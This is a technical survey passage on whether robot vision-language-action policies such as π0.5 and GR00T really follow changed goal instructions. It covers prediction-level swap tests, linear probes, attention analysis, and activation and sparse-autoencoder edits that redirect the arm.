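Lack of variety may not be the whole cause. The transformed demonstrations raised GR00T's success on exchanged positions in every suite, but only to between 7% and 38%. The method helped less with changed requests, where π0.5's average rose from 21% to 28%. This smaller effect is expected, because demonstrations that vary the scene under a fixed instruction do not require a policy to distinguish several goals in one scene. The few extra demonstrations by Fang and colleagues varied the goal within a scene, and they made π0.5 more likely to do the alternative tasks.

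An agent with one-hot goal codes could learn the same instruction shortcut if each code always came with the same movement. Coordinates make this shortcut less likely because they specify the target's location. But an agent trained in one maze might still learn a fixed route for each target. Moving the walls while keeping the target in place would test for this.

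## Swaps scored on single predictions and inside the network

A tester can swap the goal without letting the agent act. The tester gives the policy a recorded observation with the original goal, then the same observation with another goal, and compares the two predicted actions. This is quick and works on recordings from a physical robot, where nobody can restore the scene exactly. The goals also don't have to be in language. If the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, the tester can compute the exact distance between the network's two probability distributions. Most robot policies give only samples, so the tester also needs the noise floor, which is how much the samples differ when the goal stays the same.

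### Naming the other ball

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *HandsOn*, ran this test on policies that control simulated robots with dexterous hands. In one task, the instruction names which of two balls the robot has to put in a bowl. The researchers took the camera images and robot readings from 500 human demonstrations, at the first frame and half a second later, which gave 1,000 inputs. For each input, they drew two predictions with the correct instruction and one with an instruction that named the other ball. They compared where the predictions placed the palm one second ahead.

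| Policy | Distance when the name changes | Distance when nothing changes | Correct name gives the prediction closer to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 14.8 cm | 7.0 cm | 92% |
| DM0.5 | 17.0 cm | 8.2 cm | 88% |
| LingBot-VLA | 8.5 cm | 8.1 cm | 71% |
| HY-Embodied | 7.3 cm | 8.8 cm | 61% |

HY-Embodied's predicted hand position moves by 7.3 cm when the name changes, but its predictions start from random noise and differ by 8.8 cm even when the instruction stays the same (third column). The 7.3 cm therefore doesn't show that the model responds to the name. Part of π0.5's 14.8 cm is noise too, but if the noise is about equally large under both instructions, the name itself accounts for at least 7.8 cm.

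Distance also doesn't show direction, so the last column compares each prediction with what the demonstrator did. If the name had no effect, the result would be about 50%. HY-Embodied's 61% therefore suggests a slight response to the name that the average distance is too coarse to detect.

Luo and colleagues used π0.5's two predictions as markers for the two balls to determine which ball each policy was heading for. They kept the 314 first frames where the predictions were at least 8 cm apart. DM0.5 headed for the original ball in 93% of frames when the instruction named it, and in 10% when the instruction named the other ball. The figures were 58% and 57% for HY-Embodied, and 74% and 71% for LingBot-VLA.

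LingBot-VLA usually headed for the ball the demonstrator had picked, even when the instruction named the other one, so something in the observation must have indicated that ball. The layout doesn't reveal the demonstrator's choice in any simple way, since a classifier that used only the layout was right 53% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer. Most of the frames came from the policy's own training data, and Luo and colleagues suggest that the policy may have memorised individual scenes. An earlier checkpoint scored 55% under both instructions, which fits this explanation. In a new layout, a policy that had memorised scenes would presumably choose a ball roughly at random.

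### What one prediction leaves out

The recorded frames come from people carrying out the original task, so the demonstrator's hand may already be moving towards the original ball by the second frame. In a real run, the policy's own errors accumulate and take it to positions that no demonstration contains, where the goal may influence it differently. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, for example, the instruction had lost most of its effect on GR00T's predictions by step 75. A small difference can also grow, because the policy is a little closer to one of the objects at each new observation.

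A policy may also get the first second right and still fail to finish the task. The best policy trained on all 50 of the benchmark's demonstrated tasks averaged 29.1% success in complete runs.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* includes a similar test on frames recorded with a real UR5e arm. The researchers kept the camera images and changed only the part of the network's internal state that corresponds to the instruction. The predicted movement turned towards the newly named object in about three quarters of 48 cases. This held for a policy trained on the standard demonstrations and for two trained on several layouts, although training on the extra layouts had greatly improved performance in complete runs on this arm. The test can show that the instruction selects a target, but not whether the policy would find that target if someone moved it.

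A tester can also start both predictions from the same random numbers, so that there is no noise to measure. Jiang and colleagues did this with the inputs from one successful LIBERO-Object run for each of their four policies, and also converted the networks' intermediate layers into predicted movements. In all four, naming another visible object changed the predictions more than naming an absent one, and a random sentence changed them most. So the instruction affects the computation of movements even in a suite where these policies nearly always fetch the usual item. But the researchers measured only the size of the change, not whether the movement turned towards the named object. Removing the noise also left no ordinary variation to compare the change with.

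### Whether the network represents the new goal

A VLA converts each word and each patch of the camera images into a vector, which the layers of the network update in turn. The part that generates movements uses the resulting vectors. To test whether the vectors contain some piece of information, researchers often train a linear probe, φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is an internal vector and w and b are fitted to examples with known answers. If the probe gives correct answers for new examples, the information is decodable.

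Jiang and colleagues trained probes to identify the object named in the instruction, using every combination of ten LIBERO-Object scenes and the six items in each. Accuracy was close to perfect for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, although these policies seldom went for the named item after a swap. But the probes' input was the average of the vectors at the instruction's words, which include the object's name. They could fail only if the network had erased that word, so the result shows little more than that the network received the new instruction. A probe could just as easily decode a target position from a network that receives it as coordinates.

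Their other analyses are more informative. They split the variation in these vectors into 12 components and estimated how much of each depended on the scene alone and how much on the named object alone. Fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the object's in all 12 components, at every layer they analysed from the second onward. This would be expected if the policy had learned a scene shortcut, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it causes the behaviour.

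They also estimated that the instruction supplies 25.6–27.9% of what π0.5's movement generator receives through attention on LIBERO, and they call this contribution weak. Whether it is weak is hard to judge, because an instruction has only about ten words while each camera image enters the network as 256 vectors.

A stronger test is whether the network connects the name with the right object in the image. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the vectors for an object's name give to different parts of the image in the five LIBERO-Object scenes where they had changed the requested object. In π0.5, attention to the requested object was 4.5 times the image average, compared with 2.3 times for whatever stood in that object's training position and 1.0 for the scene's usual target. Yet the gripper hardly ever closed on the requested object first. π0 behaved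 much the same, but its attention to the requested object was below the image average. A network can therefore represent the new goal and its location without that goal controlling the arm. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish such a network from one that never located the object.

The connection also varies between objects. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction changed to "BBQ sauce". Zhang and colleagues found that the name "BBQ sauce" draws no more attention to that bottle than other names do, while the names of the soup, butter, pudding and orange juice do draw more attention to their objects. Jiang and colleagues' example may therefore be one of the worst cases for π0.5.

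### Estimates that should depend on the goal

The time remaining in a task should change when the goal changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on an early layer of π0.5 to estimate this quantity, defined as τ = 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. On ordinary recordings, the probe explained 95% of the variation in τ. They then changed the fruit named in the instruction but kept the recorded images. A robot reaching for the pear makes no progress towards fetching the apple, so the estimate should have stayed near 1. Instead, it fell almost exactly as it had with the original instruction, because the probe tracked progress through the recorded movement regardless of the instruction.

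Bhardwaj and colleagues call this weak decodability, which requires only a correlation in ordinary data. Strong decodability requires the estimate to change correctly when the goal does. To obtain it, they trained a new probe on a later layer and included recordings with swapped instructions, all labelled τ = 1. This probe stayed near 1 after a swap and fell normally under the original instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variation on ordinary recordings. Part of that loss comes from the later layer, which contains less information about progress. The new probe could also do well without estimating progress on the swapped task, by detecting that the named fruit doesn't match the movement in the recording.

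Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed for eventual success on LIBERO-Goal. The probe's target was 0.99ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵗ at step t of a successful run, which rises to 1 at the end, and 0 throughout a failed run. In pairs of moments from the same task and time step, the probe on π0.5 scored the more promising moment higher about 92% of the time, so its scores reflected more than the task and the time step.

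They then swapped the instruction and kept the images. If the probe measured progress towards the stated goal, an almost finished bowl task should have scored lower when the instruction was to open a drawer. π0.5's internal vectors changed a little, but with the main probe the original goal scored higher in only 53.7% of pairs. On average, the original goal scored 0.12 higher with that probe, 0.08 lower with one trained with another random seed and 0.02 lower with one on a different layer. A control that bypassed the instruction showed exactly zero change over 14,080 pairs, so the small shifts came from the language input, but they had no consistent direction.

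A readout of this kind can still be useful when the goal stays fixed. The researchers used the probe to help choose among 16 movements sampled from π0.5 and tried out in the simulator. The success rate at pushing a plate was 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when the movement was chosen at random from the samples. The selection also used the simulator's own reward and success check, so the improvement wasn't due to the probe alone. But a score that ranks states well within one task may be useless for telling whether the agent is pursuing its given goal.

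### Changing the internal state

To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and observe the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this with progress by shifting the internal vector along the probe's own direction:

z̃ = z + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w

The shift changes the probe's output by exactly Δ, which was set to a fifth of the task. When the shift was applied at the first layer, probes on the later layers registered no change in progress, and the predicted movements didn't become more like those from a later stage of the task. The direction was good for reading progress but had no useful effect on behaviour.

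Task information can have more influence. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examined 45 runs in which an altered instruction had made π0.5 do a different trained task. For the same observation, the researchers compared the model's internal state under the altered instruction with its state under each of the ten training instructions. The closest match was the instruction for the task the robot had done in 34 runs, whereas wording alone had identified that task in 22.

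They then replaced the vectors that π0.5's movement generator uses with vectors computed from another task's instruction and opening camera view. They did this at every prediction while the robot was moving, and left the real scene and instruction unchanged. They tested all 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the second task's object was present in the first task's scene, with four runs per pair.

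With the inserted state, the arm ended closer to the other task's object than to the original task's object in 109 of 200 runs. This never happened in 200 control runs. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 runs. But neither policy completed the other task, and both stopped completing the original task, which they had completed in every control run.

The policies may still have had the skill. The inserted state contained a fixed opening view of another scene, so the movement generator had no current picture of the hand approaching the object, which alone could prevent a grasp. The images from the other scene may also have contributed to the redirection. In a separate test on single predictions, the researchers kept the observation and inserted only the states for other instructions. The resulting change in movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with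 the inserted task's demonstration and 0.18 with those of other tasks, so the instruction has some effect of its own.

The arm may also have gone to a remembered place instead of the object. For π0.5, the four runs of a pair usually agreed, with the swap redirecting the arm every time in 25 pairs and never in 21. LIBERO-Object's targets share two training places, five to each, so about 22 of 50 pairs would be expected to have both objects at the same place. In those pairs, going to the other object's remembered place would take the arm to the usual item. The match between 21 and 22 could be a coincidence, but it is easy to check by sorting the pairs by whether their objects share a place.

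### Editing one word while the cameras stay live

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, made a much narrower change to π0.5, editing only the internal vectors of the word or words that specify the goal. The policy still received current images. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one LIBERO-Spatial scene, the instruction asked for the bowl on the stove. When they replaced the features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet", π0.5 put the bowl from the cabinet on the plate in all 20 runs. Random features never had this effect in that scene.

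A simpler edit, copying the whole vector from the other instruction, also redirected all ten runs in each of two Spatial scenes. This makes the frozen view a likely reason for the missing completions in the earlier experiment, though the two experiments used different scenes.

The researchers chose scenes where π0.5 was easy to redirect. In the Spatial scenes it rarely succeeded without an instruction, and in the four LIBERO-Object scenes an ordinary instruction swap had worked in five of five runs. When given the second instruction as text, the unedited policy completed the second task in at least 19 of 20 runs. The edit therefore selected a skill the policy already had in that scene. One of the Object edits changed the request from cream cheese to alphabet soup, which the policy can fetch there by recall alone.

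A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. In the stove scene, another method of choosing 16 features redirected none of 20 runs, although the goal word clearly mattered. Success also depended on the layer. In the 18-layer network, edits to the goal word worked up to layer 6 (counting from 0) for locations but only up to layer 2 for object names. When the researchers also changed the image vectors, edits worked up to layer 13, apparently because the information that selects the task had spread from the word to the images. A probe on the word's vector in a late layer could therefore still identify the goal, even though changing that vector would no longer redirect the arm.

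An edit can change what a policy writes about its goal without changing where it reaches. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) describes a two-armed policy that writes a plan before moving. The researchers swapped the internal directions for the two sides, and the plan switched sides in 17 of the 21 runs where it had named one. In 8 of those 17 runs, the robot still reached with the arm specified in the instruction, and in the other 9 it stopped. It never reached with the arm named in the new plan, so a written plan is poor evidence that a goal swap has taken effect.

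### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In π0.5, an instruction can affect movements by two routes. Information from the object's name can enter the image vectors, which helps to mark the object in the current view, and the movement generator then uses those vectors. The generator can also use the words directly. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the corresponding attention to zero. They did this in LIBERO-Object scenes where the requested object had changed places with another but the instruction was unchanged, so this wasn't a goal swap.

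| Route blocked (200 runs each) | First closes on the moved object | First closes at its old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the images | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The second column excludes runs in which the object had moved to the suite's other training place, because recall could also have led the gripper there. Completions can therefore exceed the figure in that column.

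The route through the images leads the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it back to the old place. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same spot, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked. Blocking the direct route didn't help π0, which still went to the old place in 198 of 200 runs. This fits the finding that π0's attention doesn't follow the name to the object.

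Zhang and colleagues also swapped the goal on one route at a time. In the orange juice task, they sent the original instruction to the images and a second object's instruction directly to the movement generator. In 16 of 50 runs, the gripper first closed where the second object had been during training. It never did so when the direct route carried the original instruction or none. When no instruction reached the images, it went there in all 50 runs. The direct route seems to carry the instruction shortcut, at least for some objects.

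The researchers used this result to correct the policy without training it:

ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d

Here v is the network's update as it turns random noise into a movement, v_g is the part that depends on the name's effect on the main camera's image vectors, and v_d is the part that depends on the direct route. In the Object suite of LIBERO-CF, which does swap the goal, the correction raised the share of runs in which π0.5 first closed on the named object from 7.4% to 28.4%, and completions from 5.6% to 12.8%. So π0.5 already had the skill to fetch the named object in some of the runs where it would otherwise have ignored that object.

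After objects changed places in LIBERO-Goal, the corrected policy went first to the right target in 435 of 500 runs but failed to complete the task in 236 of those. The goal could therefore steer the arm even when the policy couldn't finish the task. Of these failures, 149 came from tasks that none of the tested methods completed, so the new layouts may have made some of those tasks impossible. The other 87 are better evidence that the policy lacked the skill to finish.

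The correction also shows that amplifying the whole instruction, as Fang and colleagues do, is risky because it strengthens both routes, including the one that leads to the old place. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to the relocated alphabet soup, π0.5 reached the soup in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21, and mostly closed on the butter now in the soup's old place. The same could happen with a goal code or coordinates if the agent has learned both to locate the goal in its current view and to recall a movement from the goal input alone.
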